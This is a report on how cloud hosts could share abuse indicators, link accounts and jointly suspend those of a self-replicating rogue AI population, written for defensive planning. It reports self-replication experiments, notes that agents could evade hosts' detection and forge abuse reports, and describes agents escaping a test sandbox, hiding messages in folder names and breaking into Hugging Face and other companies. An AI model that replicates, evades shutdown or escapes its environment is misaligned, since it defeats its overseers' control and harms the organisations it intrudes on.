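# Sharing abuse indicators between hosting providers and suspending rogue AI accounts together

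## Why a rogue AI population would rent from many hosts

Coordinated account suspension is a proposed defence against rogue AI systems, which nobody controls and which run on rented computers. The companies that rent out the computers would pool the signs of abuse they find, work out which accounts belong together, and suspend those accounts at the same time. No scheme built for this purpose appears to exist, so the evidence on how one might work comes mostly from older arrangements against spam, terrorist propaganda, child-abuse images, money laundering and botnets (networks of hijacked computers under a single operator).

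A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on computers outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for it. A rogue AI population is a group of many copies of such an agent that share resources or aims and can replace the copies they lose. A host is any company that rents out computing capacity, including the largest clouds, small resellers and "neoclouds", which are newer firms that mainly rent out graphics processors (GPUs) for AI work. A host that suspends an account stops its machines and blocks access to them, and can undo both, whereas termination is permanent.

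### How renting a machine works

A customer opens an account with an email address and a means of payment. Hosts vary in how strictly they check these details. The customer then chooses a machine. The cheapest kind is a virtual private server, a slice of a physical computer that behaves like a whole one. Running a large AI model usually requires GPUs, which cost more. The host's software starts the machine within minutes, provides its network address and a login key, and bills by the hour or month. Customers can do all this on a web page or through a program, so a new customer may never deal with an employee of the host.

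A rogue AI needs only a modest income to rent the hardware it runs on. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put the price of a single A100 GPU, which can run a capable model of 27 billion parameters, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440 over thirty days. A larger model in their tests needed two of the faster H100 chips, at $5 to $8 an hour.

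Some hosts require little besides payment. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) presents software that rents servers from SporeStack, a marketplace that takes Bitcoin. The process it describes includes no identity check. The software requests an invoice, pays it and receives a token, a string of characters that authorises purchases. It then uses the token to order a server, creates a new login key, installs its own code on the server and gives the server a Bitcoin wallet.

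### METR's model of rogue replication

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, proposed a threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation in July 2023. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) summarises this as the capacity to acquire resources, make copies and adapt to new obstacles. METR followed it with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. Air and colleagues credit that work with defining agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

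The sequence begins when a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, leave their developer's control. A thief may copy them, the developer may publish them, or an agent may copy itself out. Some copies then run with nobody responsible for them. They earn or steal money and spend it on computing capacity to start further copies, which do the same. The population can grow as long as the average copy brings in more money than its machine costs. Police, hosts and developers eventually notice, and the population then lasts only if enough copies avoid being found and shut down. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, use "rogue replication" for the end of this sequence, a self-sustaining population that no party can shut down.

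METR reported no decisive barrier to AI agents forming a rogue population. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market in business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a supplier or a manager to redirect a payment, would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It judged that the agents could use shell companies to get past basic identity checks, and could also get hardware by buying gaming GPUs from ordinary shops. METR doubted that the authorities could shut the agents down, because the agents could spread their machines across many small hidden clusters instead of using one large data centre. After talking with experts, it concluded that agents which competently used known anonymity tools could probably conceal most of those clusters.

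Much depends on the word "competently". Anonymity tools fail through small lapses, such as reusing a key or paying from the wrong wallet, and a large population has many chances to make one. However, a lapse only helps a defender who can see it. If one host sees the first use of a key and another host sees the second, neither can tell that the key was reused. METR's argument also shows a limit of the remedy, since no host can suspend a GPU that a shell company has bought and runs on its own premises.

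METR's 2023 framework did not require the agent to exfiltrate its own weights. An agent can instead send requests to a commercial model over the internet, and then it needs only a cheap server to run the program that calls the model. Such a population depends on the model's developer as well as its hosts, and the developer can cut it off centrally. A population that runs its own weights does not depend on the developer but has to find GPUs.

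*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an AI agent could earn the money to run and copy itself. Customers pay into a cryptocurrency wallet that the agent controls, and the agent uses that money to pay for compute and storage. Once its savings exceed a set budget, it rents another machine and installs a copy of itself there. This requires hosts and model providers that accept cryptocurrency, and the paper points to a growing number of them.

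### The evidence up to October 2026

Self-replication is narrower than rogue replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself, with weights, code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. A copy can meet that definition and still be shut down because it can't pay for its server.

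The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to measure the skills a model would need to replicate on its own. The tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's identity. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and compute and struggled to copy themselves onto machines and stay there. AISI considered success in real conditions unlikely, since the tasks are simplified and a real agent would have to complete the whole chain undetected. The results are still a problem for hosts, because they would encounter a rogue AI population when it rents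 compute, which is among the steps the models handled best.

Those results are more than a year old, and copying has since become easier. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research had agents break into a prepared server, take login details from it, transfer a model with its software and get the copy to answer requests. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 81%. Both installed a copy of Qwen, a model with public weights, because they had no access to their own weights. In a separate run, given a single prompt, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from machine to machine in 2 hours and 41 minutes, starting in Canada and going on to the United States, Finland and India. Three providers supplied the four machines.

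The researchers had rented the target machines themselves and planted one easy flaw in each. The targets had no layered defences, and the prompt told the agent which one to attack. The experiment supports the claim that copies can spread across hosts. But because the agents broke into machines instead of renting them, it leaves open whether an agent could keep dozens of accounts paid and in good standing.

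Dogariu and Pouwelse tested, only in simulation, a program that pays for its own servers by following fixed rules, without a language model. Every twelve hours each server checks its funds, extends its lease if less than thirty days remain, and orders a new server if it can pay for one and still keep a reserve. Starting with €10,000, the program built a fleet of 33 servers, and without income the last lease ran out on day 153. With simulated income the fleet held between about 40 and 80 servers for 510 days, but the researchers had set that income at ten times the rent, largely because their test network lost about half the payments. Rent is therefore a serious constraint, and a population that cannot earn money will lose its servers even if no host suspends it.

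In this design, a server with less than two days of lease left sends its Bitcoin to the running server that holds the most, so the fleet loses only the machine when the lease expires. If a host suspended the server suddenly, the fleet would also lose the Bitcoin, because no other server keeps a copy of the wallet's secret.

In the real 2026 incidents described here, by contrast, the agents were working on tasks that people had set, in tests that the AI companies or their contractors ran. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic entered outside computer systems without authorisation during research or security tests. A Gemini model guessed credentials and got into the systems of three companies. A Meta model changed another firm's internal systems, and Claude models reached the production systems of three organisations. OpenAI's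 agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them.

None of these sources documents a self-sustaining population of rogue agents running on rented computers. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its evaluations. This is weak evidence that no such population exists, because one that hid well would not appear in a company's disclosures. Without a documented case, the argument for preparing rests on the trend in capabilities and on what human attackers already do.

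The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines "loss of control" as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts this definition in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. A rogue population that hosts could remove in an afternoon would not meet it. Coordinated suspension is an attempt to act while removal is still that easy.

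### How one host handles abuse

Hosts already deal with fraudsters, spammers and state-backed hackers. Kelly and Saade (2025), in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describe the work in three phases on the basis of what several hosts told them. ("IaaS" is infrastructure as a service, the trade term for rented computing.)

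In the first phase, onboarding, the host collects enough information to fingerprint a new customer and their device, then checks whether the network address, location, email domain, company details and payment information are consistent. If they aren't, the host adds steps, such as asking the customer to switch off a virtual private network, which hides the true address, or to hold an identity document up to the camera. In rare cases, it pays an outside firm for full verification. Kelly and Saade warn that AI-generated documents, faces and voices increasingly defeat such checks, which is a problem when the applicant is itself an AI system.

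Detection starts once the account is running. Automated systems score accounts for risk and look for unusual behaviour. Accounts get closer scrutiny if they are new, become active after a long gap, or resemble accounts the host has already caught. Outsiders also send complaints. An alert or complaint then triggers automated steps and human review. The host can watch the account more closely, limit what it may rent, suspend it or terminate it. The investigation also produces a behavioural profile that the host can use to find similar accounts.

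Commercial pressure works against each phase. Customers want to sign up quickly and do not want their host inspecting their machines. Mature hosts respond by concentrating on the riskiest accounts, so an account that looks ordinary gets little scrutiny. This description comes from firms willing to spend a year in a working group on abuse, so it probably overstates how well the industry as a whole handles abuse. Kelly and Saade endorse the recommendation that hosts refuse cryptocurrency unless it arrives through an accredited platform that checks its customers' identities, whereas SporeStack's business is based on accepting it directly.

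Even a diligent host sees only its own customers. A host in the working group told Kelly and Saade that adversaries were using several clouds at once, which made them "harder to corner". That host could see some malicious activity on a rival's platform but could not act on it. The adversaries also placed very light loads on any one platform. Resellers see even less, because they typically hold their customers' subscriber details but cannot see what the machines do.

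A rogue population would have the same reasons to spread as these human attackers, plus the need to find GPUs wherever they are available. But spreading also has drawbacks, which favour using a handful of hosts over hundreds. Each additional host means another sign-up check and payment trail. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, and moving it between hosts produces traffic that somebody might notice. A model too big for one machine also needs its GPUs close together, so splitting a single copy between hosts is difficult.

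### Two hundred accounts at five hosts

In a hypothetical case, one rogue population holds 200 accounts at five hosts. A and B are very large clouds, with 60 and 50 accounts, which the agents use to rent ordinary servers for doing paid work, committing fraud and passing messages. C and D are neoclouds, with 40 and 30 accounts, which the agents use to rent GPUs and run the model. E is a small reseller that takes cryptocurrency. Its 20 accounts sit nearly idle, each storing the weights and a restart script. Gruetzemacher warns that dormant copies like these could restart the population once the defenders relax.

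The 60 accounts at A have different names, cards and regions, so they don't stand out among its other customers. C has a better chance of noticing, because 40 GPU accounts are a visible share of a small firm's business. But C sees only large model files arriving and GPUs under steady load, and its honest customers' accounts look the same. E sees email addresses and incoming payments.

If C works it out anyway and suspends all 40, the population loses more than half of its GPU accounts. It keeps its 30 accounts at D, its income from A and B, and its reserves at E, and it can use the income to open new accounts at D or at a sixth host. C's profile of the accounts, including their wallets and start-up scripts, stays in C's files, so some weeks later A may suspend a dozen accounts for card fraud and close the matter without knowing that they belonged to a larger group.

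### Sharing, linking and suspending

"Cooperation between hosts" can mean three different tasks, which people often confuse. One is sharing indicators, which means passing on data that suggest misuse. Host C might send the other four hosts a wallet address and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) of the start-up script. The recipients need not agree on what the data prove. Host A searches its records, finds four accounts that paid from the wallet, and opens its own inquiry.

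Linking accounts at different hosts means judging that they have the same operator. A's four accounts may belong to the population, or to four strangers who bought their cryptocurrency at the same exchange, which paid out from a single wallet. A match alone isn't enough evidence to tell which, and somebody has to decide whether the accounts are linked when C is sure and A is not.

Hosts can suspend accounts at the same time while sharing little data, because each host needs only an agreed time and a list of accounts. A court could give each of the five hosts its own account numbers without revealing what the others held. Hosts can also link all 200 accounts and leave them running for another week in the hope of finding more.

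Mistakes do more harm as a case moves from data to action. A bad indicator wastes an hour of an analyst's time at host A, but a bad link puts an innocent customer's name among the suspects at several companies. If the hosts then suspend the listed accounts together, a business that keeps its main servers at A and its backups at B to protect against trouble at either one loses both at once.

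## What counts as an abuse indicator, and how indicators link accounts

An abuse indicator is a piece of data that suggests someone is misusing an account. It can be a single value, such as a wallet address, or a pattern, such as forty accounts that all start the same kind of machine within a minute. Network defenders have a close equivalent, the "indicator of compromise". *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) defines these as observable traces of an attacker or of the attacker's methods, tools and infrastructure. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published the document.

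A match only gives a host a reason to look at an account. It is stronger evidence when the matching data are hard or expensive for the operator to change, stay valid for a long time, and are shared by few innocent customers.

Paine and colleagues rank indicators with the "pyramid of pain", a scheme from 2013. The lowest level is file hashes, which an attacker can change with almost no effort. The higher levels are, in order, network addresses, domain names, traces on a network or machine, tools, and the attacker's methods. Indicators near the top last longer but match more innocent activity. The pyramid leaves out the names, payment cards and phone numbers that a host sees when it bills an attacker, probably because a company defending its own network never sees them.

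### Four kinds of indicator

Identifiers are the details a customer supplies to sign up and pay, such as an email address, a phone number or a payment token. Email addresses cost almost nothing to replace. Okta, which sells login and identity software, recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video service between June 2023 and July 2026, all from only 251 network addresses. The service's sign-up list contained throwaway email domains. A phone number costs a little more to replace, and a payment card more again, because a bank has to issue it. A cryptocurrency wallet is free, but it has to be funded, and anybody can see the transfer on a public ledger such as Bitcoin's. An identifier can stay valid for years if the operator keeps using it. Strangers seldom share an email address or a card, though a web agency may use one card to pay for dozens of clients.

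Network traces show where a connection comes from and what software opened it. An operator can easily change IP addresses, and an old address soon becomes unreliable evidence because cloud companies reassign addresses from one customer to another. Innocent customers also share addresses with many other people. *One IP address, many users*, an analysis from the network company Cloudflare by Giotsas and Fayed, explains that hundreds or even thousands of people can be behind one address, some because they use the same VPN and others because their internet provider has too few addresses to go round. A connection fingerprint records technical details such as the encryption options a program offers when it opens a secure connection. It may last until somebody updates the software, but it identifies the software rather than the person using it. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent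 Are You?*, cite earlier work showing that several different programs can have the same fingerprint.

Artefacts are things the operator puts on the rented machine, including login keys, start-up scripts and machine images (saved copies of a fully configured system). A login key can be replaced in seconds, but while it is in use it is among the best indicators a host can have, because two strangers will almost never generate the same key by chance. A machine image takes longer to rebuild, but thousands of customers may start from the same public image. Hosts can compare files by their hashes. According to Paine and colleagues, a sound hash effectively never matches a different file, but a trivial edit to the file changes its hash.

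Behavioural indicators cover timing, spending and the order in which a new customer sets things up. An operator has to work differently to change them, so they may stay useful for months. However, they are the hardest indicators to discover, and innocent customers match them most often. In January 2023 AlienVault, an open exchange for indicators, held about 5.5 million file hashes but only 631 entries for attacker groups, which describe combinations of methods. Kelly and Saade recommend using machine learning to find behavioural indicators, because it can detect combinations of factors that a human investigator would miss. An idle account provides little data for this, and host E's twenty accounts are nearly idle.

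The pyramid reflects how hard each kind of indicator is for a human attacker to change. An AI agent may be able to rewrite a script or rebuild an image in minutes, which would make indicators in the middle of the pyramid expire sooner. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes a campaign in which a criminal's AI agents switched network addresses with no human help. Agents would find it harder to get a bank to issue a new card or to hide where all their money came from. Payment data may therefore stay useful against a rogue population for longer than most technical traces.

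Short-lived indicators are still worth checking because attackers don't always change them. Hosts would have to keep refreshing a list of servers that run Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for simulating attacks that real attackers also use. But in Paine and colleagues' experience of protecting public bodies, such lists disrupted attackers. Automated systems can also gradually lower the weight of an ageing indicator, so that it still adds to the evidence but can't trigger an alarm alone.

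### Model files and agent fingerprints

A hash of a model's weights file can serve as an indicator, because a rogue population that runs its own model has to store the weights somewhere. Further training or conversion to another format changes the hash. If the file is unaltered but the model is popular, the hash will also match legitimate customers. For example, a hash of Qwen, the model that Palisade's agents copied, would match every customer with the same file. A match would be much stronger evidence if the weights had leaked from a developer and no customer had a lawful reason to hold them. In either case, the host would have to read its customers' disks to find a match, which encryption may prevent and customers would resent.

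Researchers have had more success recognising AI agents by their behaviour on websites. Kang and colleagues built a site that recorded connections, mouse movements and keystrokes, and ran six agent systems through it thirty times each. Their classifier distinguished the six from one another and from human visitors without error. It relied on how the agents used the pages, which a host renting out the agent's machine wouldn't normally see. With connection fingerprints alone, accuracy fell to 77%, and the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI looked almost identical.

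In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of 14 models was running an agent. It reached an F1 score of up to 0.96. (F1 combines the share of cases that a classifier finds with the share of its answers that are right.) But this required every model to use the same harness, the program that connects a model to a browser. With a different harness the score fell to near chance, and training on both harnesses raised it only to between 0.74 and 0.81. The classifier was also poor at detecting when a model was not one it had been trained on. A rogue population running a modified model in its own harness would pose both problems.

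A host can see traffic more easily than mouse movements. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) identified agents from the pattern of traffic between them and their users, with an F1 of 0.82, though it often confused general-purpose agents with one another. The amount of computing used is a less promising indicator. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that misuse needs enough computing to stand out to a cloud provider.

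Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would identify only the model or the agent framework. Thousands of lawful customers may run the same model and framework, and a match would not show who owns the agent or whether anyone authorised its actions.

### Accounts as a graph

An investigator can link accounts by drawing them as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each account is a node, and an edge joins two accounts that share an indicator. The edge's weight is higher when the indicator more strongly suggests that one operator runs both accounts. Accounts with enough weight between them form a cluster.

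Payment companies already use shared indicators to link accounts. *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud* (2021) describes a firm that paid customers a bonus for inviting ten friends, then noticed several winners sending their credits to one account. The investigators built a graph from records of invitations, phone numbers and devices to find the rest of the ring. *Uncovering Insurance Fraud Conspiracy with Network Learning* (2020), a study of the payment service Alipay, uses a graph in which both accounts and devices are nodes, and each device is linked to every account that has logged in from it. The method relies on two patterns: accounts close together in the graph tend to be of the same type, and organised fraudsters form differently shaped groups from ordinary customers.

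A simple method weights each indicator by its rarity. If a pool contains N accounts and n of them show an indicator, the weight can be log₁₀(N/n). In a pool of 1,000,000 accounts, a login key found on 4 accounts gets a weight of 5.4, and a VPN address that 10,000 accounts have used gets a weight of 2. If the investigator requires a total of 5 to link two accounts, sharing the key is enough by itself, but accounts that share the VPN address would need other indicators in common.

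Without weights, that VPN address would link the population to many unrelated accounts. Suppose the population's 30 accounts at host D log in through it, along with 9,970 others. Software that treats any shared indicator as a link would put all 10,000 in one cluster. It would then add every account that shares an office connection or a card with any of those, and so on. Investigators can limit this by ignoring very common indicators or by requiring two different kinds of link.

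Similar mistakes already happen when people treat an IP address as a single customer. Cloudflare describes an Austrian court order that made internet providers block 11 of its addresses to stop 14 websites. For two days, the block also cut off thousands of unrelated sites that used the same addresses. Giotsas and Fayed found that website owners limited traffic from addresses shared by an internet provider's customers three times as often as traffic from other addresses. Yet on average, a smaller proportion of the requests from shared addresses were automated, 7% against 13.1%.

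A correct link between accounts can also mislead, because accounts with the same operator may serve unrelated customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic identified some of the accounts by their shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It also compared network addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. But the accused companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. If a rogue population bought access in the same way, a host that traced one of its accounts to a reseller could easily mistake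 all of the reseller's accounts for part of the population.

### How accurately investigators link accounts

Anthropic published no error rate, and the available measurements come from consumer fraud. For *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018), 23 people who wrote fake reviews for money revealed 1,356 of their Google Play accounts. The researchers trained a model on these and used it to attribute another 1,308 accounts to the same people, one of whom controlled at least 217. More than a year later, 2,068 of the 2,664 accounts were still active, so Google had apparently either not found these clusters or not acted on them.

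*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) measures what a graph adds to ordinary fraud detection. The researchers planted rings of cooperating accounts in simulated payment data. Adding graph information raised the number of planted transactions a model caught in the test data from 30 of 39 to all 39, but lowered its success rate on other frauds from 89.2% to 88.4%. Transactions from the same ring could appear in both the training and the test data, giving the model an advantage it would lack against a new ring. Both studies also used a single service or data set, whereas hosts would have to link customers across rival companies that record different information.

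### Why most flags can be wrong

When very few accounts are rogue, even an accurate indicator produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the five hosts have 1,000,000 accounts between them, of which 200 are rogue. A payment indicator matches 90% of the rogue accounts and 0.1% of the innocent ones. It flags 180 rogue accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 15% of the flags are correct. If the hosts suspended every flagged account, they would cut off more than five innocent customers for each rogue account.

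Suppose the hosts also have an independent indicator, based on how customers set up their machines, that matches 90% of rogue accounts and 1% of innocent ones. Of the accounts already flagged, 162 rogue and about 10 innocent ones also match this indicator. If the hosts flag only accounts that match both indicators, about 94% of the flags are right, but 38 rogue accounts are missed.

The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before any check, the odds that an account is rogue are about 1 to 5,000. Each match multiplies the odds by the indicator's hit rate divided by its false-positive rate. This ratio is 900 for the payment indicator (0.9/0.001) and 90 for the set-up indicator (0.9/0.01). Together, the two matches raise the odds to about 16 to 1.

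The multiplication is valid only if the indicators are independent, meaning that an innocent customer who matches one is no more likely than anybody else to match the other. In practice, the same cause often produces both matches. For example, a popular agent framework might pay through one cryptocurrency service and set up every machine in the same order. If 300 of the 1,000 innocent customers flagged for their payments use that framework, about 300 could also match the set-up indicator instead of 10, and only about 35% of the remaining flags would be right. Adding up the weights in a graph also assumes independence, so three edges that come from one framework should together count roughly as one.

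In a real example, Kang and colleagues trained one classifier on connection fingerprints and another on the headers that accompany web requests. Neither ever identified Google's agent correctly, because at the network level it looks so much like Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Using both classifiers would not have helped. Missed accounts can also have a common cause. The 38 accounts missed in the calculation probably include many of the dormant ones at host E.

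The share of correct flags also depends on how common rogue accounts are at the host applying the indicator. If host C has 2,000 accounts, 40 of them rogue, the payment indicator flags 36 rogue accounts and about 2 innocent ones, so about 95% of its flags are correct. If host A has 600,000 accounts, 60 of them rogue, the same indicator flags 54 rogue accounts and about 600 innocent ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct. C could therefore recommend an indicator in good faith that would lead A to suspend hundreds of innocent customers. The rates in these examples are invented because nobody has a confirmed set of rogue accounts to measure them on.

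### Rogue agents and other automated customers

Even if hosts have linked the accounts correctly and know that AI agents are running them, the accounts might belong to a criminal, a careless customer or a legitimate company. Only a rogue population of AI agents has nobody responsible for it, and there may be no sign of this on the rented machines.

The campaign that Google investigated shows how closely a criminal's agents can resemble a legitimate customer's. According to Biometric Update, the attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours. The agents looked for weaknesses, collected the credentials and solved technical problems on their own. They ran inside the cloud account of an organisation the attacker had already breached. The organisation's cloud host would have seen agents working unattended from a legitimate customer's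 addresses, and suspending the account would have hurt the victim.

A careless customer might give an agent a task and a payment card and then stop watching it. The hosting provider can then contact the customer, who can switch the agent off. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were closer to this case than to a rogue population, because OpenAI was running them in a test. A legitimate company's accounts may be the most closely linked, since the company has no reason to use different cards, keys or scripts for them.

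Asking the customer for an explanation would clear many companies and careless users. It works less well on criminals, who can lie, and on AI agents, which can write emails and forge documents. Where the money goes may be a better clue, because a criminal eventually takes profits out, while a rogue population would spend most of its income on computing. But any growing business also reinvests its income in computing. Goemans and colleagues suggest weighing several signals together. A warning about the content of a customer's work, combined with a jump in computing, could justify a closer look unless both fit the legitimate purpose of a verified user. They also mention unique IDs for agents. If most lawful fleets carried such IDs, hosts could clear them quickly, but until then a missing ID would mean little.

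A host may not need to know whether the agents are rogue before an ordinary suspension, because card fraud and attacks on other computers break its rules whoever commits them. It's more important to find out whether the account has an innocent owner, since cancelling a stolen key may then be enough.

The distinction matters more when a host decides what to do about the accounts it hasn't found. After a suspension, police can still look for a criminal, and a careless customer can shut down the remaining agents. A rogue population has no human operator to find or to shut down the surviving copies, and those copies can rebuild it. Writing to the customer before suspending an account could also warn the other copies. So a host that can't rule out a rogue population has reason to look for linked accounts elsewhere before it acts, even if a human criminal is more likely.

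### STIX and the Traffic Light Protocol

A host that shares an indicator also has to send context, or the recipient can't judge how strong a match is as evidence of abuse. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format for sending both. A STIX record can contain the indicator, the dates between which it is valid, the sender's confidence in it and links to related records. The receiving host's software can read the record automatically. C's record for the start-up script could include the script's hash, the number of accounts that used it and the date C last saw it.

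The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that senders use to limit how far recipients may share information. TLP:CLEAR allows sharing with anyone, and TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a defined community. TLP:AMBER limits sharing to the recipient's organisation and its clients, TLP:AMBER+STRICT to the organisation alone, and TLP:RED to those who took part in the original exchange. (Paine and colleagues' original text swaps the two amber labels.) If E resold A's machines, A could forward a TLP:AMBER indicator to E as its client, but not a TLP:AMBER+STRICT one. The labels don't determine whether a recipient may suspend an account because of the indicator, and nothing technical stops a recipient from ignoring them.

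Neither standard can restore context that the sender has removed. Paine and colleagues observe that defenders sometimes cut details to protect privacy, and that they share less in large groups and in groups whose members don't trust each other. If C deleted the payment history and the list of related accounts before sending its record, A couldn't tell whether the hash it received came from a rogue agent's script or a popular installer.

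## Abuse reports sent from one company to another

The simplest way to share an indicator is to send a notice, or abuse report, in which one party tells one host about one account or address. The host alone decides what to do, and often the sender never learns the outcome. A blocklist, by contrast, distributes the same claim of abuse to all its subscribers.

### From the sender to the decision

Suppose host C sees one of its suspicious machines exchanging traffic with an outside address. C looks up who holds that address. Five regional registries distribute the internet's addresses, and their public records name the organisation that holds each block and usually give an email address for complaints. If the reseller E uses addresses that belong to A, the record may name only A, which then has to pass the report on to E. Many large hosts prefer a web form that asks for the address, some evidence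 and the time of the activity. The time is needed because cloud addresses are reassigned from one customer to another.

Organisations that send reports in bulk use formats that software can read. The Abuse Reporting Format (ARF), an internet standard since 2010, is an email in three parts: an explanation for a human reader, a set of labelled fields, and the offending message or its headers. Its designers intended it for reporting spam. XARF, the extended version, covers other kinds of abuse, such as phishing pages and attempts to guess passwords. Unlike a STIX record, which can describe a threat to any number of recipients, an XARF report is a request for one host to deal with one incident.

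At the host's abuse desk, software merges duplicate reports, matches the address and time in each report to an account, and ranks the report by severity. An analyst or an automated rule then compares the evidence with the host's own logs. The host can act against the account, reject the report, or forward it to the customer with a deadline. Forwarding makes sense when an intruder has taken over an honest customer's machine, since the customer usually wants to fix it.

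The Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG) is an industry association of mailbox providers, network operators, hosts and security firms. Its *Anti-Abuse Best Common Practices for Hosting and Cloud Service Providers* (2015) recommends that hosts vet customers before serving them, keep a working address for complaints, monitor their own networks as well as reading outside reports, and handle the most serious cases first. M3AAWG can't compel hosts to follow these recommendations, and the hosts that most need them have the least reason to join.

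### Restricting an account or suspending it

A host that accepts a report still has to choose how severely to respond. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud outlines targeted response to cyber threats* that Google Cloud prefers the narrowest measure that works. If somebody misuses a customer's AI services or mines cryptocurrency on the customer's machines, Google slows the malicious traffic and lets the rest continue. It can also restrict a single compromised user. It suspends a whole project only when the platform's integrity or the customer's bill is at serious risk, and the customer can appeal the suspension. Google also writes abuse notices to a log that the customer's own security software can read.

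This policy suits the ordinary case, in which a thief has stolen a key from an honest account owner. It is a poor fit for a rogue AI population, whose accounts contain no honest work to protect. Slowing an agent's traffic leaves its files and wallet in place and warns it that the host is watching. Google would also have trouble telling the two cases apart, because it doesn't inspect the processes inside customers' virtual machines. It infers mining from processor and memory use and from bursts of new machines, and a rogue agent running a model might produce similar readings. This account of the policy comes from Google, which gives no figures on how often it chooses each measure.

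### Experiments on whether reports work

Vasek and Moore tested the effect of reports in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012). Over two months in late 2011, they studied websites that volunteers had reported to StopBadware, a non-profit organisation, for spreading malware. They sent no notice about some sites, a minimal notice about others and a detailed notice about the rest. Within a day, 32% of the sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those with none. After 16 days, 62% and 45% were clean. Minimal notices had about the same result as no notice.

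In *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup* (2016), Çetin and colleagues tested whether it matters who sends an abuse report. They sent detailed notices about websites infected by the Asprox botnet under three identities: a private individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation. The notices sped up clean-up, but the researchers found no evidence that notices from better-known senders worked better. Only a minority of hosts opened the accompanying page of advice. Those that did were much more likely to remove the infection, but this may simply be because more diligent hosts are more likely to read advice.

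The second result is good news for a small host like C, which A may never have heard of. But if a detailed report from a stranger works as well as one from a respected body, a rogue agent could get honest customers suspended by writing convincing false reports about them. It could also hide the true reports among thousands of false ones.

Neither experiment involved a customer who wanted to stay hidden. Forwarding the details to owners of hacked websites helps because most of them gain from a clean-up, but the same details would help the operator of a rogue account evade detection. C could send A the full evidence and ask A not to forward it, but A's automated system might forward it anyway.

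### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, worked partly through a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud host. For more than a week, OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done, so the case shows how companies exchange notices when each holds part of the evidence.

OpenAI described the incident in a technical report. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tests that required them to exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and let them install software only through an internal service called Artifactory. From July 8 they used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They also turned it into a message board by writing messages into folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days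 at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

On July 9 the agents took over the customer's program at Modal and began using it as a relay. That day they also found a leaked password for an account at a storage service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and began storing files and stolen credentials there. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on July 11 the agents uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers return its own secrets, and that afternoon they ran their first command on a server. They went from a single worker process to administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours. The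 attack ended on July 13.

Modal could have seen very little sign of abuse. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the customer had built the program to compile and run code from anyone on the internet and had left it open without a login. Running strangers' code was therefore normal there. The agents stayed inside that customer's container and did not breach Modal's own platform. Inspecting the outgoing traffic more closely might have revealed a relay, but suspending the account would have punished a legitimate customer for carelessness.

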